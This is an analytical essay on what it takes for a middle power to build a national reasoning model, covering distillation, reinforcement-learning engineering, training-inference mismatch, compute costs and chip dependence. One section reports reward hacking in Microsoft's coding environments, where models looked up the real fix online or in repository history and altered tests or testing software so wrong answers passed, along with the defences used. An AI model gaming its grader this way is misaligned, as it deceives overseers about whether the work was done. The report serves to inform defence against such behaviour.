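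Microsoft AI objects to distillation on principle, arguing that imitated abilities are too brittle to support long training afterwards. Mistral, however, fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million public answers written by R1 and still improved it with reinforcement learning. According to *Magistral*, this second step added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and code. Microsoft's run was much longer, so its objection may still hold beyond R1's level.

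For a government, the stronger objection to distillation is dependence, since the country needs a new teacher model each time the field advances. The teacher in nearly all of these projects was R1, a Chinese model. A government that refuses to use Chinese models for sensitive work would have to decide whether to accept a model trained on their answers.

American companies have made their models harder to distil by hiding chains of thought, checking some customers more closely and limiting access to Mythos to vetted organisations. These measures do not affect R1 or other models that people have already downloaded. Countries can therefore still use distillation to reach the level of the best open-weight model, and the restrictions matter most to a country that hopes to use distillation to get closer to the frontier.

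### How the recipe has aged

DeepSeek no longer trains its models the way it trained R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published 17 months after R1, describes the new method. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using fine-tuning and then GRPO with settings close to the earlier ones. It then merges more than ten specialists into one model by *on-policy distillation*, which has entirely replaced the round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

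Unlike in ordinary distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers. At every token, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is:

```
L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ )
```

π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist number i, wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

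This gives far more information than GRPO, which assigns a single score to an answer of perhaps 10,000 tokens. The student also trains on the kinds of mistakes it makes. Earlier versions of the method compared probabilities only for the token the student had chosen, which took less computing but made training unstable, so DeepSeek compares them over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek says the merged model largely avoids the performance loss that mixing several kinds of reinforcement learning often causes.

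All the teachers are DeepSeek's own models, so this form of distillation does not make the company depend on anyone else, but a developer must first train every specialist. V4 also drops the separate reward models that judged R1's answers to ordinary requests. Instead, DeepSeek trains the model both to answer these requests and to grade its own answers against written criteria, which reduces the number of human judgements needed.

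Microsoft AI independently developed a similar structure. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agent tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. The two companies merge their specialists differently, but both still train them with GRPO and checkable rewards. A country that learned the 2025 recipe could keep those two elements but would have to replace the later stages.

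A middle power would also have to aim higher than R1. R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025. Less than a year and a half later, Microsoft's model scored 97.0%. A perfect copy of R1 would have been a notable national achievement in early 2025, but by mid-2026 it would have been well behind models that anyone can download.

### Is a secret algorithm still a barrier?

The reinforcement-learning recipe is not a barrier to training a model at R1's level. Companies in China, France and the United States have produced strong reasoning with several different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and two of them started from their own models without using a teacher model's reasoning traces. ByteDance found that DeepSeek's paper had left out parts of the recipe and published them within two months. The most detailed comparison of recipes found no single choice that a team had to get right.

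The leading American companies may have better methods that they keep secret. Published results cannot rule this out, but they suggest a limit on how much such methods help. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its model about three to six months behind the best closed models of the time on reasoning tests. Differences in data and computing probably account for part of that gap, so secret algorithms would account for only part of it. This is DeepSeek's own estimate, and it does not cover models that other companies had not released.

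None of the successful teams closely resembles a new national laboratory. ByteDance, Microsoft and Mistral already had experienced engineers, and most of the smaller groups started from Qwen models. In a better test, a public team in a middle power would apply a published recipe to a base model its own country had trained from scratch, such as Apertus, without using reasoning traces from any other model. The team should also run the same code on a Qwen model of similar size, test both on competition problems and agent tasks that appeared after training, and publish the failed runs along with the successful one.

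If both models improved about as much as Mistral's did, the published recipe would be enough for a newcomer. If only Qwen improved, the country's main problem would be pre-training. If neither improved, the team would lack some skill that ByteDance and Mistral had but did not write down.

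## The engineering skills that papers do not convey

Sociologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for skills that people have not written down or cannot write down. It passes mainly between people who work together. Two well-known studies, one of lasers and one of nuclear weapons, help in judging how much a lack of it could hold back a new AI laboratory.

### Lasers and bombs

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser newly invented by a Canadian defence laboratory. The design was in print, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who already had one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some scientists failed even after direct contact. Collins later explained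 that one reason was a wire from the capacitor that had to be short. Some people with working lasers had made it short without realising that it mattered, so they could not have mentioned this in a paper, but a visitor who copied their setup would have got it right.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that designers could not settle a design with calculations and computer programs alone. They also needed judgement, which they learned from senior colleagues and nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain took longer than the United States to build and test a bomb, even though Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and British scientists had worked on it. Producing the plutonium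 took up much of that time, so the comparison is weak evidence about design skill. They concluded that if states stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the skill would die out and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

Written instructions were not enough in either case. The Soviet Union and Britain still built their bombs, so the missing skills delayed them but did not stop them.

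AI differs from both cases because a laboratory can publish a working program, which it cannot do with a laser. Anyone who downloads the program gets every detail of it, including those the laboratory never noticed were important. The program's results still depend on the chips, the model and the settings. The size of the remaining barrier therefore depends on how much of the skill engineers have turned into software.

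### Keeping the chips busy

In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from fresh rollouts, and as Olmo's idle chips showed, generating these takes much longer than updating the weights. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) gives an example of a batch with 64 problems and eight attempts at each, or 512 rollouts. At 32,000 tokens each, the rollouts total about 16 million tokens. One H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model generates roughly 1,200 tokens a second across all rollouts, so the batch takes about 3.7 hours. Eight chips would cut this to 28 minutes, but even at that pace, 10,400 updates, as many as R1-Zero had, would take more than six months.

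Adding chips helps only partly, because rollouts vary in length. Rollouts for the same problem can run from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and GRPO cannot compare them until the longest is finished. If the whole system waits for the slowest rollout, most of the chips sit idle.

Developers therefore run generation and training at the same time on separate chips, an approach called asynchronous training. *Magistral* describes three groups of workers. Generators write rollouts without pausing, verifiers score each one as it finishes, and trainers collect the scored rollouts and update the weights. The trainers then send the new weights straight to the generators' chips, which takes less than five seconds even for large models. The generators switch to the new weights in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the model may have written one long answer. They also keep their cache, a store of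 intermediate results for the text so far, even though older weights produced it, because Mistral found that recomputing it was unnecessary.

The drawback is that some rollouts are stale, meaning an older version of the model generated them. Hugging Face found three ways to handle this, which developers often combine. The software can discard rollouts beyond a certain age, limit how many can wait in the queue, or adjust how much each one counts. Microsoft AI sends out new weights after every five updates and discards any rollout more than 40 updates old.

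These rules are simple, but they interact with the rest of the recipe in ways that a newcomer could easily miss:

- Short answers finish first. A trainer that uses whatever arrives first will learn from too many short answers, so Mistral designed its system to keep the mix of lengths unchanged.
- Long answers are the stalest, and they usually belong to the hardest problems. When Microsoft allowed longer answers, it cut the learning rate by a tenth to keep training stable.
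- Many recipes keep most successful attempts and drop many failed ones. Hugging Face warns that the survivors can be older than the average rollout, so a limit on the age of the whole batch can let very stale ones through. The software has to record which version of the model wrote each rollout.

Sending the weights is also difficult. At two bytes per parameter, Microsoft's trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. The training chips and the generating chips divide it into different slices and sometimes use different number formats. Before a run starts, Microsoft's software plans which slice each training chip must send to which generating chip and how to convert it, then reuses this plan for every transfer. Separate groups of chips carry out the transfers in parallel, which is faster and limits the damage if one group fails.

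### Why two programs disagree about the same model

The training-inference mismatch, which Khatri and colleagues reduced with more precise arithmetic, arises because generators and trainers run different software. Generators use programs suited to producing text quickly, such as vLLM and SGLang, while trainers use programs suited to adjusting weights, such as FSDP and Megatron.

The mismatch starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of additions for every token, and the two programs order them differently. Even one program can change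 the order depending on how many other requests the chip is handling.

Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can make the router pick one in the generator and the other in the trainer, so the token passes through different weights. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with an ordinary one. The ordinary model had only small disagreements, while the mixture-of-experts model also had a few very large ones. These became more common when the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

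*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the mismatch at token t as:

```
δₜ = log π_train(token t) − log π_rollout(token t)
```

Here π_train is the probability calculated by the training software and π_rollout the one calculated by the generating software. In a run on a small Qwen model, the average difference between their natural logarithms was tiny, but the largest was close to 1, so one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In another example, the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software rated a colon and a new line as the most likely continuation.

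Small differences can add up over a long answer. If one program makes each of 10,000 tokens 0.1% more likely than the other does, it makes the whole answer about 22,000 times more likely. If the differences vary randomly in direction, they mostly cancel out, and the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by around 10%.

The mismatch does harm because the trainer raises the probability of good answers as it calculates it, but the generator produces the next answers, so an improvement in the trainer may not carry over. When the researchers recalculated token probabilities after the first few updates on school mathematics problems, 17.3% had moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when there was no mismatch.

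### What makes runs collapse

To test whether mismatch alone can ruin a run, the same researchers built VeXact, a generator that uses the trainer's model code and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs agree exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, once with vLLM as the generator and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first but began to fail after step 280, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

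They got a similar result with GRPO on a smaller model, and the failure was hard to detect. Engineers often monitor how far the model has moved from its previous version. In one failing run, this measure looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect instead that noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low. If the mismatch were only rounding noise, it should have stayed roughly constant, and the learning rate should not have affected it.

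They also found an early warning. The average answer tripled in length at around step 100, long before the collapse. They proved that the error in an update is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length makes the possible error nine times as large. Their remedy detects this jump and later begins to halve the learning rate at regular intervals, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This kept a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model stable.

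The two explanations are compatible, since rounding errors could start the trouble and large updates could amplify it. The VeXact runs are the stronger evidence about cause, because removing the mismatch was the only change. The main comparisons in *Beyond Precision* do not include a run without mismatch, so the rising mismatch there could have been a symptom of another problem. Training the same model on the same data with VeXact at the original learning rate could settle this. If it still collapsed at around step 300, the mismatch could not have been the cause.

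Mismatch does not always lead to collapse. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics without correcting for it, and all three improved, with average gains of 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points across five tests. The training problems were easier than those in the runs that collapsed, and probably needed shorter answers.

### Remedies and how easily they go wrong

A common remedy is importance correction, which multiplies each token's effect on the update by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities. The ratio can be enormous for a few tokens, so developers cap it. Yu and colleagues show why choosing the cap is difficult:

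```
k = p / q = p + (1 − p)·e^ε
```

- p is the trainer's probability for the token, and q is the generator's.
- k is the correction ratio.
- ε measures the disagreement as a difference in log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p).

When the disagreement ε is 1, the ratio k is only 1.02 for a token the trainer gives a probability of 99%, but 2.55 for one it gives 10%. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore affect only the second token. Yu and colleagues instead set the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is tighter for more probable tokens. This gave the best average on all three models, though its lead over the best older method on the first model was small.

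They also found that a small change in the rule can ruin training. One model scored 28.9% before reinforcement learning, 31.4% after training with a fixed cap of 2, and 8.9% after training with a cap of 1.13. Adding a seemingly harmless lower limit to the new method reduced its score from 34.8% to 6.0%.

Developers have several other remedies, and many teams use more than one:

| Remedy | How it works | What researchers found |
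|---|---|---|
| Identical arithmetic | Both programs do the same sums in the same order | VeXact runs stayed stable, but this way of calculating is slower |
| Number format | Both programs use the same format, or one that keeps more digits | Microsoft AI got more stable training with a 16-bit format in both programs than with coarser ones; a finer 16-bit format added at most 0.3 points for Yu and colleagues |
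| Routing replay | The trainer uses the experts that the generator picked | Microsoft uses it, as does DeepSeek |
| Sampling masks | The trainer ignores tokens that the generator was not allowed to pick | Without masks, Microsoft's training could go wrong within a few steps |
| Importance correction | The trainer reweights each token, usually up to a cap | In *Beyond Precision*, only one version prevented collapse |
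| Rejecting answers | The trainer skips answers on which the programs disagree too much | Combined with capped importance correction, it came close to VeXact's results |
| Lower learning rate | The trainer makes smaller updates | It stabilised both models in *Beyond Precision* |

The VeXact paper notes that without an exact reference run, developers mostly set the thresholds for these corrections by trial and error. A newcomer can copy a published threshold, but it may not suit another model.

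### How Microsoft rescued its runs

Microsoft AI is unusually open about what went wrong with MAI-Thinking-1. Early in the project, small mismatches between the generator and the trainer sometimes built up during a run until the model's performance suddenly dropped. Restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the drop often failed, because some of the damage was already in the weights many steps before it appeared in the scores.

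Microsoft's engineers used *self-distillation* instead. They collected correct answers the model had written during the run and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them. This taught the new copy most of what the old model had learned without passing on its damaged weights, and the engineers resumed reinforcement learning from there. They also used the method to transfer progress to newer base models. DeepSeek had done something similar with R1, but did not describe it as a way to rescue a failed run.

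Microsoft ran many experiments to learn which answers to use. About a million were enough, and adding far more risked leaving the model too little variety to keep exploring. Answers from early in the run made the new model worse, and answers from the final checkpoint alone did worse than a mixture from several late checkpoints. A random selection also worked better than choosing the shortest answers, even though short answers seemed a sensible way to get concise reasoning.

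Some warning signs were equally hard to predict. As answers grew longer, foreign words began to appear in the model's English reasoning, and this coincided with jumps in the mismatch. So Microsoft rewarded the model for staying in English, partly to keep training stable. DeepSeek and Mistral had described language mixing mainly as a nuisance for readers.

Engineers also have to keep training running when hardware fails. Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them to generate rollouts, and machines fail regularly at that scale. Each server that generates rollouts tests itself and restarts if something is wrong. The software that distributes requests stops using a faulty server and checks it several times before using it again, while other servers retry the interrupted rollouts. A separate monitor checks whether training has stalled even though every machine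 seems healthy.

Pre-training had similar problems. Microsoft lost 51 hours on the base model's main run, which reached 90% of the speed of an uninterrupted run. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from problems such as network faults and memory pressure that slowed training without stopping it. To make faults easier to trace, the engineers accepted slower training in order to make it exactly repeatable, so that two runs with the same setup produced identical weights.

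Much of this performance came from repeated attempts. The base model was the fifth major version of the design, and changing the design often made the software less efficient. After one redesign, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that Microsoft could use fell from 22% to about 16%, and the engineers then raised it to 20%. They made more than 20 such improvements over the project.

### Building tasks that a model cannot cheat

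An agent's practice environment consists of a task, a grader that decides whether the model succeeded, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the model can run commands without affecting anything else. Microsoft built its software environments from pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most were unusable:

| Requirement | Pull requests left |
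|---|---|
| All public pull requests collected | 102 million |
| Accepted into the project, fairly small, with tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent could get the software running | 2.08 million |
| At least one test failed before the fix and passed after it | 745,000 |
| The grader repeatedly rejected the unfixed code and accepted the real fix | 266,000 |

Some environments failed the last check only because the training cluster had different time limits, memory or network rules from the machines Microsoft had built them on. Many of the environments that passed still had poor instructions, such as "fix things", so the model would have had to guess what the hidden tests checked. Microsoft used another AI agent to rewrite these instructions so that they explained the task without giving away the solution.

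The scale can be much larger. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese company MiniMax trained one of its models with more than 100,000 different agent set-ups and environments.

Microsoft found three main kinds of reward hacking in these environments:

- The model searched the internet for the original programmer's fix. Microsoft blocked network access or limited it to what the task required.
- It looked for the fix in the project's stored history. Microsoft deleted everything that came after the starting point but kept the earlier history, because programmers have legitimate uses for it.
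- It altered the tests. Microsoft restored the test files before grading and kept some tests hidden, but the model could still change the testing software itself so that wrong answers passed.

Reward hacking is hard to detect from the scores, which rise whether the model is improving or cheating. Microsoft has a language model read the rollouts and flag suspicious ones for people to check, and the company keeps adding defences as it finds new tricks. A published list of known tricks helps a newcomer, but a new kind of task can bring new loopholes, and somebody has to read enough rollouts to notice them.

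### What engineers have turned into software

Much of this engineering is now available to download. In March 2026, Hugging Face compared 16 open-source libraries for reinforcement learning. ByteDance, Alibaba, Nvidia, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI had each released one, and Sea AI Lab in Singapore had released another, OAT. Nearly all of them run generation and training on separate chips. Half use Ray, a general tool that distributes work among machines and restarts parts that fail. The libraries include code for managing queues, transferring weights and handling stale rollouts, and several can correct for differences between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities.

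This is strong evidence that not all reinforcement-learning engineering is tacit knowledge. A team that downloads one of these libraries gets working code, which is more than Collins's scientists could get from a paper, and can practise with it cheaply. The VeXact researchers built on ByteDance's library, verl, and ran their GRPO experiments on one machine with eight H100s. A university group could reproduce a collapse on similar equipment and learn how to stop it.

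Teams that adapt an existing model can avoid some of the difficulties by using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In an example from Hugging Face, the trainer has to send only about 50 megabytes after each update instead of the whole model, so weight transfer is hardly a problem. Most of the libraries support LoRA.

The libraries are less complete for large mixture-of-experts models. Training these models efficiently requires placing different experts on different chips, which several of the libraries cannot do. Hugging Face also reported that none of the 16 libraries supported routing replay or sampling masks, both of which Microsoft used. A reader asked whether Megatron, which several of the libraries rely on, already had routing replay, so the gap may have been smaller than Hugging Face reported.

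Microsoft AI says it wrote its own reinforcement-learning framework because the open-source ones could not handle asynchronous training on several thousand GPUs. It cites only three of them, and a company of its size may also want control over its own software. Its generators still run on SGLang, which is open source.

### What still takes practice

The libraries do not diagnose a failing run. A falling reward can come from mismatch, stale rollouts, a poor learning rate or a faulty grader, and the warning signs vary. In some of the VeXact experiments, the reward and the size of the updates went wrong together, while in others the reward fell long before anything else looked unusual. An engineer who has seen several collapses has a better idea of what to check first.

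Some choices also depend on judgement that is hard to reduce to a rule. Mistral found that reinforcement learning was sensitive to the wording of the model's instructions. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" made its answers more varied, which helped it explore. Few engineers would have predicted this from the GRPO formula. Software can make some choices for engineers, as Microsoft's did with the upper clip.

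Running thousands of chips together is the hardest skill to practise, because a team can't learn it on a small cluster. A small cluster doesn't reveal how often machines fail in a large one, or what happens when thousands of generators need new weights at the same time. Practising at full scale also makes mistakes large. One wasted day on Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job would use about 117,000 GPU-hours, roughly four-fifths of what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training, though Microsoft's chips are much newer.

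Most of this knowledge has not been written down, but it seems that it could be. The original R1 preprint did not explain how to deal with training-inference mismatch. By September 2026, researchers had measured it, reproduced the collapses and compared at least ten ways of handling it. A fast follower can benefit from such research if it can accept a delay of a year or more, but a laboratory at the frontier will meet new problems before anyone has published a solution.

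The barrier is therefore already low for a team adapting a moderately sized model. It is higher for a team training a large mixture-of-experts model from scratch, but the available evidence cannot show how much higher, because the companies that have described such runs already had experienced engineers.

A better test would be for a team with no veterans of a leading laboratory to train such a model on 1,000 or more chips with an unmodified open-source library. The team would need to publish how many runs collapsed, how long each diagnosis took and how much chip time it lost. A successful first run would mean that the software had supplied most of the necessary skill. If the first run went badly and the second went much better with the same people and code, the team had needed practice.

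Other developments could lower the barrier even if teams gained no experience. Teams would need less judgement if the same correction thresholds worked on many models. They would not have to deal with mismatch at all if generators and trainers always agreed exactly. DeepSeek has already written faster code for this kind of consistent arithmetic for its V4 model. Coding agents might also learn to diagnose failed runs, though a country that relied on foreign agents for this would have another dependency.

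Conversely, if a national team had the chips, the libraries and the papers but could not complete a stable run until it hired somebody who had done it before, Collins's finding about lasers would still apply to language models.

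## How much computing power and money it takes

For a team that adapts an existing model, renting chips is a minor expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour for chips of the H100's generation. At those prices, the roughly 76,000 GPU-hours used for Singapore's 70-billion-parameter adaptation would cost $114,000 to $228,000. Even if experiments took ten times as many hours as the final run, the total would be about $2.5 million at most. Training from scratch costs far more. At the same prices, the 6 million GPU-hours used for Apertus, the Swiss model, would cost $9 million to $18 million, not counting experiments.

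### A modest national model

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a useful model below the frontier. They assumed a model about as demanding as DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An operation is one addition or multiplication. They worked out the number of chips as follows:

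```
chips = total operations / (training time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved)
```

They assumed that the H100 peaks at 2,000 trillion operations a second and the older A100 at 312 trillion, and that training would run at 55.2% of peak speed on either chip. A 90-day run would then need about 350 H100s or 2,240 A100s. They priced an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, then added 30% for the rest of the machinery, plus import duty and electricity.

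The totals were $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s. The lower figure in each pair is for a 150-day run, which needs fewer chips. Electricity never cost more than $360,000. Malagon and colleagues conclude that a government short of money or chips can train for longer.

However, the study assumes that each chip performs about 1,100 trillion operations a second, which is very optimistic. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training averaged roughly 340 trillion, taking 2.66 million GPU-hours for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that speed, the 90-day run would need around 1,100 H100s and cost $48 million, just under the $52 million that the study treats as the most a government could afford. Brazil's 16% import duty would raise the cost to $56 million. The study seems to leave this duty out, since its totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical. A 150-day run at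 that speed would cost about $29 million without the duty, so training for longer would still cost less.

The estimate also leaves out staff, data, experiments, failed runs and post-training. For this money, a country would get a base model but not yet an assistant that its officials could use. However, it would still own the chips and could use them for the next model.

### A strong model from scratch

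MAI-Base-1, the base of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, is a better guide to what a strong model took in 2026. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The model uses two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Microsoft AI gives 34.7 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens of pre-training and 3.55 trillion of mid-training:

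```
6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations
```

That is about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. A GB200 can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Microsoft achieved about 20% of this, or 5 × 10¹⁴. The time on 8,192 chips is therefore:

```
7 × 10²⁴ / (8,192 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 20 days
```

Microsoft recorded 51 hours of lost time, about 10% of the main run. As a rough check, that puts the run at about 21 days.

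On 1,000 chips, the same work would take 162 days, even if nothing went wrong. It would use roughly as many chip-hours as on the larger cluster, about 4 million. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre full of chips from this generation earns nearly $200 million a month. At about two kilowatts per chip, the site would hold around 50,000 chips, which implies a price of roughly $5.50 per chip-hour. At that price, pre-training and mid-training would cost about $22 million on either cluster, but the country with 1,000 chips would finish nearly five months later.

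Reinforcement learning adds to this computing requirement. Microsoft's largest job used 4,864 GB300s, a newer chip, but the company does not say how long it ran. If it ran for five weeks, it would have used as many chip-hours as all of the pre-training and mid-training. A country with 1,000 chips would need more than five months to match those five weeks, and about eleven months in all to train a single model. During that time the cluster could not run large experiments or serve users.

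### Why the price of the final run misleads

DeepSeek's published costs are the best-known example. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the company calculated that pre-training V3 cost $5.3 million and turning it into R1 cost another $294,000. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. The published figures leave out the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run.

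Few companies reveal what they spend on experiments, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
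|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. But Morrison and colleagues found a similar share at the Allen Institute for AI, where final runs took 18% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its final runs, which cost under $6 million, would imply a computing budget of roughly $25 million to $60 million.

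Microsoft's report shows where some of the rest goes. Before MAI-Base-1, the company trained a smaller model, with 23 billion active parameters, on another 30 trillion tokens, which took more than half as many operations as the final run. It also tested design changes on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, because many improvements seen in small models fade in large ones. Training the six smallest sizes once, at 100 tokens per active parameter, takes about 4 × 10²² operations, or half a per cent of the final run. But each accepted change became part of the baseline for the next round, so testing a hundred ideas this way takes about half as many operations as the final run.

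A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader because it can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. For a middle power, the totals are more useful than the shares. MiniMax and Z.ai, both fast followers, each spent between $140 million and $220 million in a year on computing for research alone. For MAI-Thinking-1, the final runs cost about $44 million if reinforcement learning cost as much as the earlier stages. At the shares in the table, that implies $200 million to $460 million of computing in total.

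Staff, data and everyday use cost extra. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. A national laboratory with few customers would spend much less on serving them, but a government that wants its whole civil service to use the model has to buy chips for that too. Salaries can also be a large expense for a country competing with American employers.

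### The frontier and where data centres can go

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That makes Leicht's plan for a coalition to spend $500 billion over four years look less extravagant. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s. A cluster of that size could repeat all of MAI-Base-1's training in about 39 hours if it matched Microsoft's efficiency.

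Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. A government that wants its chips at home would still find the rest hard to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. They found no major concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

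To find out why, they modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. Avoiding delays mattered most. In the US, where such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost $338 million. Chips and servers cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the investment, so cheap land or labour hardly helps.

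The time from project approval to running chips varies widely:

| Country | Typical time (months) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians, and they leave out the early stages of planning and buying land. The figure for the Emirates also doesn't account for the war with Iran, which could push the country from first to sixth in the model's ranking if it lasted. Finland, Canada and India come just behind the US, so some middle powers could compete for large data centres if they approved them faster. The European Union received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI gigafactories in June 2025, but a year later nobody had begun building one.

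The model describes what attracts commercial investors, and a government does not need its own cluster to make a profit. But a long wait may hurt a national laboratory even more than an investor, because a site that takes 42 months to open will start work with a plan made for AI models that are by then several generations old.

A small cluster avoids much of this problem. One thousand GB200s need about 2 megawatts. Malagon and colleagues found that industrial areas of São Paulo and Querétaro can generally supply 1 to 2 megawatts from the existing network, though anything above 1 megawatt may need permits or a new transformer. Above 10 megawatts, a site usually needs its own substation. Using Microsoft's 8,192 chips would cut training from five months to three weeks, but they would draw about 16 megawatts, so a government that wants this speed also has to plan for the grid.

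### Dependence on American chips

All of these estimates assume Nvidia chips, and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. The Brazil and Mexico study estimates that training a model on older A100s costs about 2.3 times as much as training it on H100s, mainly because the H100 can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but harder to keep accurate. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 and costs 2.75 times as much. A newcomer that could not make 8-bit training work would therefore save little by buying H100s, while a team as skilled as DeepSeek's would save a lot.

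Malagon and colleagues checked their clusters against the limit of 50,000 advanced chips per country in an American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. None of their clusters came near the limit, and Microsoft's would not have either. A cap of that size would stop a country from reaching the frontier but not from training a national model. A refusal aimed at one buyer, like the letter that stopped Fable 5, could block a cluster of any size.

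A country that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones, which data-centre operators normally replace every three to six years, but it would fall behind quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. After two years at that pace, the rest of the world would be buying about six times as much computing power per quarter as when the country's supply stopped.

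China shows what developers can do under such restrictions. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay described Chinese companies as short of chips because of export controls, though some get around this by renting computing power or using smuggled chips. MiniMax, for example, rents all the computing power it uses for research. Renting also spares a middle power the cost and delay of building its own computing capacity, but the supplier can stop the service overnight. Unlike most middle powers, China also has its own chipmakers.

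### Is the gap closing?

A national model has to beat the models the country could download for free, so how good it must be depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

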